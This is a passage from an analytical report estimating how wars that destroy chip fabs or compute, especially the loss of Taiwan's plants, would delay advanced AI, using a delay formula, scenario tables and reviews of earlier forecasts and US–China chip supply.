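The bottleneck rule for chip production uses the smallest share because every chip passes through every stage. For existing chips, the shares are multiplied because the losses fall on different chips. If half the chips survive and half of those have power, only a quarter can run. The next table gives rough judgements for the American part of the stock one year after a war.

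| War | Intact | With power and connections | Left to AI developers | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War confined to East Asia | 92% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| General US–China war | 75% | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| General US–Russia war | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |

The last two rows could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Many large data centres are outside cities, which should protect them from blast and fire, but an electromagnetic pulse could damage their power equipment. Even 12% of the American stock would be more than 4 million H100-equivalents, which is probably more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025.

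### Getting more from the same chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of those in operation. The leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run other companies' models or serve cloud customers.

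If these five developers had 45% of the world's compute and took over the rest, they would slightly more than double their compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a doubling would replace only about six months of growth at that rate. The share of compute held by others is also shrinking. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total and have about 80% within five years. A war in 2030 might therefore leave much less compute to take over.

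Developers could also move chips from customers to research. A company that used half its chips for each could double its research compute by closing its service entirely, but it would lose the income that pays for the chips. It would probably do better to serve fewer people at higher prices. Many customers would have nowhere cheaper to go, because demand for AI output is already growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

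Companies would also keep old chips for longer. They often replace a working chip because a newer one does more computing with the same electricity, and that reason would no longer apply if there were no newer ones. Past generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips from the H100's generation, which was no longer Nvidia's newest.

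Pooling chips in one project could give its researchers much more compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the amount of compute in a single project is what matters, and that both American and Chinese chips are divided among many companies. If a national project took half of all American AI compute, it would have about 36% of the world's total, or roughly three times OpenAI's share. The project could not use all of this compute for one training run, because Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software and developers have so far linked separate data centre campuses only for smaller runs. Separate experiments are much easier to spread across several sites.

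### How much progress could continue without new hardware

Developers can keep training better models on a fixed number of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year, puts many tests of AI on a single scale. It then uses data on each model's training compute to separate improvements due to more compute from those due to better software.

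Other estimates differ widely. An earlier study by the same lead author, using data from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found annual gains of 16-fold to 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that most of this result came from a few models, including Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models, the commenter argued, could easily match them with far less.

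If that objection is right, the higher figures describe how quickly others can catch up with a wasteful model, and the sixfold figure is a better guide to progress at the frontier. Both rates matter after a war. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a developer with only 3,000 H100s could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in four to five months instead of 13 years.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gives further reason to think that small stocks could be enough for training. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in just over three months.

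But final training runs use only a small part of developers' computing. For a company with a million H100s, such a run would take less than 1% of a year's computing. Much of the rest goes to serving customers and to experiments, most of which never lead to a released model. This helps explain why Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent gains, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

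Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute investment drives algorithmic progress. They note that compute has grown at a steady rate since 2019, and so has the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In their model, slower growth in compute therefore means proportionally slower growth in AI's abilities. The historical data don't show how strong the link is, because compute grew while algorithms improved throughout the period, and nobody has observed several years of AI research without additional chips.

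Some past gains also depended on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor in bigger models. Researchers with fixed hardware might never discover methods that help only in models too large for them to train. The same post says that in 2022 developers corrected how they balanced model size against training data. They could make that correction only once, so it is no reason to expect similar gains every year.

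A simple model shows how much the dependence on compute could matter. Assume that algorithmic efficiency depends only on how much research computing developers have done in total, and that it improved sixfold a year while that total grew 2.5-fold. Then, once no new chips arrive:

efficiency gain = (1 + 0.92 × *s* × *t*)^1.96

Here *t* is the number of years since production stopped, and *s* is research compute as a multiple of its pre-war level. The 0.92 comes from the earlier growth rate. It means a year of research on the pre-war stock would add 92% as much computing as all previous years together. The exponent makes the formula match the sixfold gain.

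| Years without new chips | Research does not depend on compute | Research compute doubles (*s* = 2) | Research compute stays the same (*s* = 1) | Research compute falls to a tenth (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6× | 7.7× | 3.6× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 36× | 21× | 7.7× | 1.4× |
| 3 | 216× | 39× | 13× | 1.6× |

In the first year, developers could fully make up for the missing chips by moving enough of their remaining ones to research. By the third year they could not, because without the war, research compute would have kept growing. In the last column, which is closer to a general war, algorithmic progress would nearly stop, even though the survivors could still train a large model.

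The model probably exaggerates the slowdown, since it attributes all past progress to compute. The number of researchers has also grown, and some of their ideas came from mathematics or from reading one another's papers. For a war confined to East Asia, a gain of 13-fold to 80-fold over three years seems reasonable. The lower figure is the result if research compute stays the same, while the upper one allows for more research chips and for progress depending less on them.

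### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI researchers, and as their share grows, past rates of progress become a less reliable guide to future progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but caution that the model's score is a single data point.

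In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast after an earlier jump in the company's results. Anthropic might instead have caught up with its rivals or spent unusually heavily on training. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. The cause of the jump matters for a post-war forecast because developers could not keep making models larger without new chips, but they would keep any speedup in their research.

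If AI systems did most of the research, losing human researchers would matter less and losing chips would matter more, because the same chips would have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations for each word fragment, so one H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed could process 500 fragments a second. If each AI researcher needed 50 fragments a second, 10,000 H100s could run 100,000 researchers. They would have plenty of ideas but very few chips left to test them, so they would have to find experiments that needed less computing or rely more on theory.

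Running large numbers of AI agents also depends on memory and on connections between chips, both of which have improved faster than raw speed. Li found that in one year, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A halt in chip production would stop both kinds of growth, so counting chips in H100-equivalents understates what AI-driven research would lose.

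*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that some people expect much faster progress if AI fully automates AI research. This is the software runaway that Whitfill and colleagues exclude from their model. If it could happen on existing hardware, a developer that kept even a few per cent of its chips might make rapid progress with no working fab anywhere. If each improvement required larger experiments than the last, progress would soon slow. The evidence does not yet show which is more likely, and the answer could change the estimated delay by more than any plausible error in the number of surviving chips would.

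### Researchers, model weights and money

Probably only a few thousand people have worked closely on training frontier models. Many live in or near San Francisco, another large group lives in London, and others live in Chinese cities. A war confined to East Asia would leave most of the American and British researchers unharmed. A general war could kill a large share of them, and survivors might have more urgent work than AI.

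AI developers' knowledge would still be easier to rebuild than chip engineers' knowledge. Much of it is in published papers and code, and a newcomer can test an idea on a small model in hours, whereas chip engineers wait months for a test wafer. The unpublished part is mainly how to make very large training runs work and which promising ideas have already failed.

Model weights, the trained values of a model's parameters, are the easiest thing to preserve. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers keep copies wherever they serve customers, so a war would probably not destroy every copy of a widely used model. Unreleased models are more vulnerable because fewer copies exist, and the files may be useless if the people or systems that hold the encryption keys are lost.

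Anyone can download open-weight models, so copies are spread around the world. The models are already very capable. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Survivors with a few servers could keep using such a model, including to help rebuild lost research code. Training data and records of past experiments would be harder to replace, since companies keep them private and may store them in only a few places.

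America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Most of that pays for expansion, and keeping existing chips running costs far less. For example, at $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity to run the $35 billion New Carlisle site at full power for a year would cost about $770 million, or roughly 2% of what the site cost to build.

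Cloud companies own almost all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone came to almost $10 billion. If a war cut off investment and Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers could rent the chips to someone else. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so they could continue their research through a financial crisis that left Anthropic and OpenAI with almost no compute.

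## Converting lost chips into years of delay

A year without new chips would delay advanced AI by less than a year, because developers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. The size of the delay depends mainly on how fast software can advance on old hardware. A short formula can convert the earlier estimates of lost production and surviving chips into a delay.

### A formula for the delay

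Gains measured in orders of magnitude can be added instead of multiplied. A tenfold gain counts as 1, a hundredfold gain as 2, a threefold gain as about 0.5 and a sixfold gain as about 0.8. If the stock of chips grows threefold in a year while algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows by about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | Effective compute still needed to reach the goal, in orders of magnitude | 3.9 |
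| *a* | Yearly growth from hardware, before the war and after recovery | 0.5 |
| *b* | Yearly growth from software, before the war and after recovery | 0.8 |
| *R* | Years without hardware growth | 5 or 15 |
| *b′* | Yearly growth from software during those years | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| *L* | Loss of existing chips, in orders of magnitude (half lost = 0.3, nine-tenths lost = 1) | 0 to 1 |

Without a war, the goal arrives after *D*/(*a* + *b*) years, which is 3.9/1.3, or three years. After a war, developers also have to make up for the lost chips, and at first only software improves. If hardware growth resumes before they reach the goal:

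arrival = *R* + (*D* + *L* − *b′R*)/(*a* + *b*)

If software alone gets them there sooner:

arrival = (*D* + *L*)/*b′*

Either way, the delay is the arrival time minus *D*/(*a* + *b*).

Both *a* and *b* are close to recent rates. Emberson estimates that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude. The sixfold yearly gain from algorithms is 0.78 orders of magnitude. *D* is only a convenient example. It puts the goal three years away, in late 2029 for a war in late 2026, so it suits a more demanding milestone than the superhuman AI researcher that some forecasters expect in 2027.

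| Case | *R* | *L* | *b′* | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Middle | 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Severe | 15 | 1 | 0.1 | 17.6 years | 14.6 years |

In the middle case, losing half the chips raises the distance to the goal from 3.9 to 4.2 orders of magnitude. Five years of software progress at 0.4 a year cover 2.0 of that, which leaves 2.2. Once hardware growth resumes, developers gain 1.3 a year, so they need another 1.7 years to reach the goal.

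Losing Taiwan's plants could lead to either the mild or the middle case. The two differ in how well research continues and in how many chips developers lose to damage, wear or military use. The severe case is closer to a general nuclear war.

### Which input matters most

When the goal lies beyond the years without hardware growth, *D* cancels out of the calculation:

delay = *R* × (1 − *b′*/(*a* + *b*)) + *L*/(*a* + *b*)

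Each year without hardware growth then delays advanced AI by 0.54 years in the mild case, 0.69 in the middle case and 0.92 in the severe case. A forecaster who is unsure whether advanced AI is five or ten years away can still estimate the delay, provided that chip production would recover before advanced AI arrives.

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time. The delay there is 3.7 years.

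| Input | Better value | Delay | Worse value | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years without hardware growth (*R*) | 3 | 2.3 years | 8 | 5.8 years |
| Software growth in those years (*b′*) | 0.6 | 2.9 years | 0.2 | 4.5 years |
| Loss of existing chips (*L*) | 0 | 3.5 years | 1 | 4.2 years |

The delay depends most on how long chip production takes to recover, which is very uncertain. The earlier estimate for the loss of Taiwan's plants alone was four to eight years.

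The previous section suggested that software would improve 13-fold to 80-fold over three years if a war were confined to East Asia, or 0.37 to 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. In the model behind the lower figure, progress slows over time, averaging about 0.3 a year over five years if research compute stays the same and 0.4 if it doubles. The mild case assumes 0.6 a year for five years, so it requires software progress to depend only weakly on compute. The middle case is a better guess for a five-year halt.

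Even if software kept its pre-war pace of 0.8 a year and no chips were lost, the goal would arrive after 4.9 years instead of 3. That 1.9-year delay is about the shortest that a five-year halt could cause, unless the war sped up AI research.

The normal pace of software progress matters too, and forecasters have got it badly wrong before. Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much compute human-level AI would need using several comparisons, some with the brain. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, concludes that effective compute has worked well as a measure of progress since then. The forecast's mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200%, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*.

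The formula converts growth of 30% a year to 0.11 and growth of 200% to 0.48. If a war left software progress untouched, each year without hardware growth would delay advanced AI by 0.81 years at the old rate of software progress, 0.51 years at the corrected rate and 0.38 years at the sixfold rate in the examples. Using the old rate, from 2020, instead of the corrected one would have overestimated the delay from a chip shortage by more than half.

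The formula may still understate delays somewhat. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years. At the growth rates used here, developers would gain a factor of ten in 0.8 years. If two years is closer to the truth, losing nine-tenths of the chips could cause a delay of up to two years instead of 0.8.

### Deciding when hardware growth has resumed

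The recovery times in this report measure how long chipmakers need to get back to their pre-war yearly output. They are suitable values for *R* because two simplifications in the formula have opposite effects. The formula ignores the small growth in the stock of chips before output has fully recovered, which overstates the delay. It also assumes that the stock then returns to its old growth rate at once, although this would take time, and so understates the delay.

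These two errors nearly cancel. Suppose there are 100 chips when the war begins, 68 of which were made in the previous year. Over the next five years, annual output is 5%, 20%, 50%, 75% and 100% of that level, and then it grows 3.2-fold a year as before. If no chips wear out, the stock reaches about 1,170 after seven years and 3,330 after eight. The formula, with *R* set to five, gives 1,000 and 3,160.

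The same example shows that the formula overstates how much existing chips matter when the goal is distant. If the war had also destroyed 90 of the first 100 chips, the stock after seven years would be 1,080, only 8% smaller. In the formula, the loss is permanent, so the stock would be 90% smaller. In practice, losing old chips matters most while there are few new ones, because researchers then have less compute for experiments, which lowers *b′*. So the 0.8 years that *L* adds in the severe case is probably too high, but the low value of *b′* in that case is partly a result of the same loss.

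The formula also assumes that chipmakers return to their old growth rate. They might grow faster for a while, since they would be repeating work that they or their competitors had already done, or slower if the war left investors poor or governments preoccupied. If hardware grew by only 0.2 a year after recovery, the delay in the middle case would be 4.2 years instead of 3.7.

Estimates of the delay from an agreed pause in AI development don't apply to a war. An agreed pause usually stops research while chips accumulate, but the loss of Taiwan would stop the supply of new chips while research continued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, distinguishes pauses in which installed compute keeps growing from a halt that also stops compute growth. At the growth rates used here, a five-year pause that stopped software progress but let chips accumulate would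 cause a delay of 3.1 years, because developers would have 2.5 orders of magnitude more hardware at the end of it. If hardware growth stopped too, the delay would be the full five years.

### A war close to the goal

If developers are close to advanced AI when the war begins, they may be able to build it with the chips they already have. The delay then depends on how close they were and hardly at all on how long the fabs take to recover.

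| Goal due without the war in | Delay, mild case | Delay, middle case | Delay, severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 years | 1.9 years | 14.6 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 14.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 3.7 years | 14.6 years |
| 3 years or more | 2.7 years | 3.7 years | 14.6 years |

In the mild case, a war six months before developers would have reached the goal delays them by seven months. Whether Taiwan's plants took five years or 20 to replace would make no difference, since developers would have reached the goal by then. In the severe case, being close to the goal doesn't help, because too little compute survives for software improvements to close even a small gap before the fabs recover.

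Existing chips matter more the closer the goal is. In the middle case, losing half of them adds about nine months to the delay if the goal was six months away, but less than three months if it was three years away.

The table assumes that the effort needed to reach a milestone is known, but it never is. A developer who seems to be six months from a milestone may be two years away, and nobody could check during the war. The estimate could also be too long. If AI systems had begun to speed up AI research by the time the war started, *b′* could exceed its usual pre-war value, and the remaining work might take weeks.

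### A range for each war

The next table applies the formula to a war in late 2026 and a goal three years away. *R* is the recovery time estimated earlier, and *L* and *b′* are rough judgements based on how much compute would still be usable. Each low figure uses the most favourable values in its row, and each high figure uses the least favourable.

| War | *R* | *L* | *b′* | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
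| Short blockade of Taiwan, plants intact | 0.5–2 | 0 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.2–1.2 |
| Taiwan's plants lost for good | 4–8 | 0–0.1 | 0.3–0.6 | 2–6 |
| Only South Korea's plants lost | 2–5 | 0–0.1 | 0.4–0.6 | 1–3.5 |
| India–Pakistan war | 0–1 | 0 | 0.7–0.8 | 0–0.5 |
| General US–Russia war, Taiwan and South Korea spared | 3–12 | 0.5–1.2 | 0.05–0.3 | 3–12 |
| General US–China war, South Korea's plants survive | 7–20 | 0.3–1 | 0.05–0.3 | 6–20 |
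| General US–China war, South Korea's plants lost too | 15–40, or never | 0.3–1 | 0.05–0.2 | 13–39, or never |

The inputs have common causes, so combining all the good values or all the bad values is more plausible than it would be if they were independent. For example, a country with a working power grid would repair its fabs sooner and also run more of its surviving chips.

The rows for general wars apply to developers in the countries at war. A country that escaped attack might develop advanced AI sooner, especially after a US–Russia war that left the Asian fabs running.

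For limited nuclear use in East Asia, the forecaster in the earlier example gave a 50% chance of losing Taiwan's plants, a 10% chance of losing only South Korea's and a 40% chance of losing neither. If these outcomes cause delays of about 4, 2 and 0.2 years respectively, the probability-weighted average delay is 2.3 years.

Even a 5% chance that a war permanently ends AI development makes the average delay infinite. A forecaster can instead give the median delay and the chance that AI development never recovers.

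### A 2026 model of attacks on compute

A model published online in July 2026 gives a partial check on these figures. It assesses whether one country could keep another from building superintelligence by destroying its compute, the threat central to the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues. The model covers the United States and China, and deliberate attacks rather than damage from a wider war, but the calculation is much the same.

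The model starts from the effective compute needed to reach milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, including superintelligence. It uses an existing forecast of growth in the world's compute and divides the total between countries using Epoch AI's data. China's share falls from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that other countries make it harder for Chinese companies to import, smuggle or rent chips. For software, it uses the AI Futures Project's model, in which compute drives algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments and more work by AI systems. Rerunning the calculation with compute removed shows how much later each milestone arrives.

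Destroying existing compute alone caused little delay, even when 90% of it was lost. The country added more compute each year than the year before, so it soon replaced most of what it had lost. Stopping chip production early caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Stopping it later caused less delay because developers had already installed most of the chips they needed. Losing both existing chips and production didn't make the peak delay much longer than losing production alone, but it kept the delay long even when war started closer to the time developers would have reached the goal.

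The longest delays came from a campaign that destroyed 90% of new compute every month. But in every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years at most. Overall, the author estimates that extensive attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

These results agree with the formula on the main points. In both, production matters more than existing chips when the goal is distant and less when it is near. The range of one to five years also overlaps with the table's two to six years for losing Taiwan's plants.

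Pooling compute nearly cancelled the delay from losing both chips and chip production. In the runs with pooling, the government gave the leading company 90% of the country's surviving compute and of all later additions, and the company used all of it for AI research instead of serving customers. After some of the lighter attacks, the leading company had more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime.

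Several assumptions make the delays short. One is that the country under attack keeps building data centres on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The author concedes that investors would probably be frightened off and that the government might have to pay instead. Another is that AI greatly accelerates its own development near the end, so algorithms improve too quickly for lost chips to matter for long. If that acceleration were weaker, the same losses would cause longer delays.

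The model's most important limitation for nuclear war is its assumption that only compute is lost, while engineers, power plants, ports, banks and the government all keep working. This fits the United States reasonably well after a war confined to Taiwan, but not after a general nuclear war, when the country might have neither electricity for its surviving chips nor staff to pool them. The model assumes that *b′* stays high, but in the severe case it falls to 0.1. The estimate of "one to five years" therefore does not apply to a war that destroys American or Chinese cities.

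### A forecast from 2023

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* is one of the few published forecasts that put a probability on nuclear war delaying AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote it for a forecasting contest in 2023. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each of ten conditions for reaching it by 2043, assuming the earlier conditions had been met, and multiplied the ten probabilities to get 0.4%. One condition was that no war would delay it past 2043.

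Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would be severe enough to delay transformative AGI past 2043, for a combined 7% chance of a war that causes this delay. The 10% was a compromise between very different sources. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043, while a group of about 30 experts and experienced forecasters gave a 2% chance that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

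They put the chance of a severe war of any kind at 40%, and the chance that such a war would cause the same delay at 75%, for a combined chance of 30%. Most of this risk came from Taiwan. Six experienced forecasters had put the chance of a deadly conflict there at 14% over five years, which extends to 36% over 15 years if the risk stays constant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely, since a country that saw a rival close to AGI might fear for its economy and security.

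These probabilities of missing a deadline are a poor guide to the length of the delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come in the last five years before that date, so a war that delayed it by three years could easily make it miss the deadline. For a 2100 deadline, they put the chance that war would prevent it at 10% rather than 30%, because the world would have decades to recover.

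### Objections to the forecast

In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic argued that a 30% chance of war derailing AGI was reasonable if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan, but not if the world was massively expanding production, which was another of the paper's ten conditions for AGI. The authors called this a great criticism and said they might have relied too much on where chips were made at the time. So far, their assumption that production would stay concentrated has held up fairly well. Production has expanded enormously since 2023, but TSMC's plants in Taiwan still handle nearly all AI processors.

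Another objection is that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* treats hardware and software as separate hurdles. One commenter wrote that compute and algorithms largely trade off against each other, so it makes little sense to ask whether there will be "sufficient compute" without saying how good the algorithms are. In a second thread, a critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average. The authors replied that their probabilities already allowed for links between the hurdles.

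On the effect of a war, the critics have the stronger argument. If developers need a fixed amount of hardware, losing the fabs stops them until the fabs are running again. If better algorithms can replace some of the hardware, as they have in recent years, the delay is shorter than the recovery, and the formula can be used to estimate roughly how much shorter.

The critic who raised the point about Taiwan also proposed counting extreme events that could bring AGI forward, such as an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI or an economic boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world on course for AGI by 2043, the forecast probability rose from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% was only an illustration, but the forecasters accepted that they had left out such events and that including them was very reasonable.

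### How later progress changes the forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce their estimates of derailment. Many forecasters now expect at least the earlier milestones well within that time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that a 2023 revision of the Bio Anchors forecast, which allowed for AI improving itself, moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now seems late.

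AI already speeds up AI development. In mid-2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled coding speed, according to Lifland and colleagues. The average in an internal Anthropic survey was a fourfold speedup. An experiment by the research group METR found a speedup of only 4% to 20%, but this is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

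War is much less likely to delay a goal past the 2043 deadline if the goal was due sooner. If war began in late 2026 and the goal was otherwise due in late 2029, it would be reached in 2032 in the mild case, 2033 in the middle case and 2044 in the severe case, so only the severe case would miss the deadline. The 70% figure for nuclear war could still be about right for a general war between the United States and China. The 75% figure for all severe wars now looks much too high, because most of those wars would be over Taiwan.

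There is also less time for a war to start. At a constant rate, a 40% chance of war over roughly 20 years becomes about 7% over three years, and a 10% chance becomes less than 2%. These figures would be higher if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that the risk of war grows as AGI approaches.

However, a superhuman AI researcher would not meet the paper's definition of transformative AGI, which also requires cheap robots in large numbers. Those robots need factories, motors and batteries as well as chips. Someone who thinks meeting the definition will take until the late 2030s can reasonably keep an estimate closer to the original one, because a delay of a few years would again push it past 2043.

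### Whether a war could speed AI up

One of the forum critics put the chance that an invasion of Taiwan would bring transformative AGI closer at "maybe 20%", and higher if the war began by about 2030. The usual argument is that war makes governments willing to spend almost anything on a promising weapon. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that American or Chinese leaders might first grasp the importance of AGI during such a conflict and start secret projects like the Manhattan Project. It predicts that this realisation would also lead to attacks on fabs and data centres.

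Pooling compute is the quickest way a government could speed up AI. By the previous section's estimate, a national project with half of American compute would have about three times OpenAI's share. If the government also doubled total research compute by taking chips from other uses, algorithms would improve about 7.7-fold in the first year. The project would then have 23 times the effective compute that the leading company had before the war, compared with 15 times if the company had kept growing normally without a war. After two years, the project would have just over 60 times the prewar level, compared with 225 times for the company without a war.

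Under these assumptions, a war would bring forward milestones due within about 15 months and delay later ones. The true cutoff is probably earlier, because the calculation assumes that the government pools the chips on the first day and that the project uses all of them well. The government would also have to persuade researchers from rival companies to work together during a war.

Speeding up a more distant goal would take much more effort. Suppose the goal is ten years away and a war stops hardware growth for five of them, while software advances at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. To arrive on time, developers would have to gain 2.0 orders of magnitude a year for the other five years, instead of 1.3. If software returned to its normal pace, the stock of chips would have to grow about 16-fold every year. Money could not make ASML and Zeiss expand that quickly. An early war could bring AI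 forward only if it led to much faster software progress, or if the main obstacle had been a lack of government money.

*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that a world war would delay AI in both the United States and China. An end to trade between them could cause an economic crisis that slowed development in both countries, and electromagnetic pulse attacks or cyberattacks on power grids would add to the delay even before any wider nuclear exchange. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, ran in a country whose factories and power stations the enemy could not reach and whose economy was growing rapidly.

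A speed-up is therefore most plausible if the war is confined to East Asia, the United States keeps its data centres, and advanced AI is already close. The speed-up also requires that, before the war, the government has not pooled compute and the leading company does not hold most of the chips.

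## Working out who would build advanced AI after the war

If a war destroyed only Taiwan's chip plants, the United States would probably have more compute than any other country for at least four years, because it already has most of the world's AI chips. A general nuclear war could put China ahead almost at once, or leave advanced AI to countries that have never trained a frontier model.

At the end of 2026 the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents, with roughly 36 million in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million elsewhere. The next table applies the earlier estimates of usable compute to these stocks. It excludes chips made after the war and assumes that China would lose the same share of its chips as the United States in any war between them.

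| War in late 2026 | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's plants lost | 29 million | 4 million | Up to 9 million |
| General US–Russia war | 4 million | 5 million | Up to 9 million |
| General US–China war | 8 million | 1 million | Up to 9 million |

### The American position without Taiwan

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its lead, because China depends on Taiwan too. The American government would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling, and the country would still have Intel and TSMC's fab in Arizona. The post presents this conclusion as uncertain and suggests that the balance depends on how quickly each country's own production grows.

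Figures from late 2026 support the point that Chinese developers depend on American chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries and bought some of Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that closing all three routes would widen the American lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. A war over Taiwan would probably close them within weeks.

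However, new American chips would be scarce. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. The article also says the Arizona plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference in time, partly because labour and water are in short supply.

If China were the enemy, American factories would also lose Chinese supplies. China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, on which chips are mounted. *Chained to China* (USCC, 2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that losing these boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) says that China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Other countries make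 circuit boards, so American companies could replace these supplies more easily than TSMC's packaging lines, but probably not in the first few months.

China might also gain more from a settlement than from capturing the fabs. The forum post suggests China could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in exchange for looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American government that did not yet think AI was decisive might accept.

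### China's chip industry

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC) makes the processors, and CXMT is the largest domestic memory supplier. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much computing as an H100.

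Some of this output still depends on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK Hynix. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei got about 3 million of these processors through a Chinese company that ordered them on its behalf, in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

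About 990,000 of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s whose memory probably came from Chinese factories. Each is equivalent to half an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s, a rough estimate of what Huawei can make in a year without foreign parts. The United States might get three times as much computing power in the first year after losing Taiwan, if its companies received everything the world could still produce, which would be 5% of pre-war output.

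High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main bottleneck. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese production is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

SMIC has little spare capacity. It is the only Chinese company that makes 7nm-class chips for customers, and its fabs ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies are competing for its 7nm lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Chinese makers of phones, cars and weapons would also want those lines after the loss of Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks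 as the United States.

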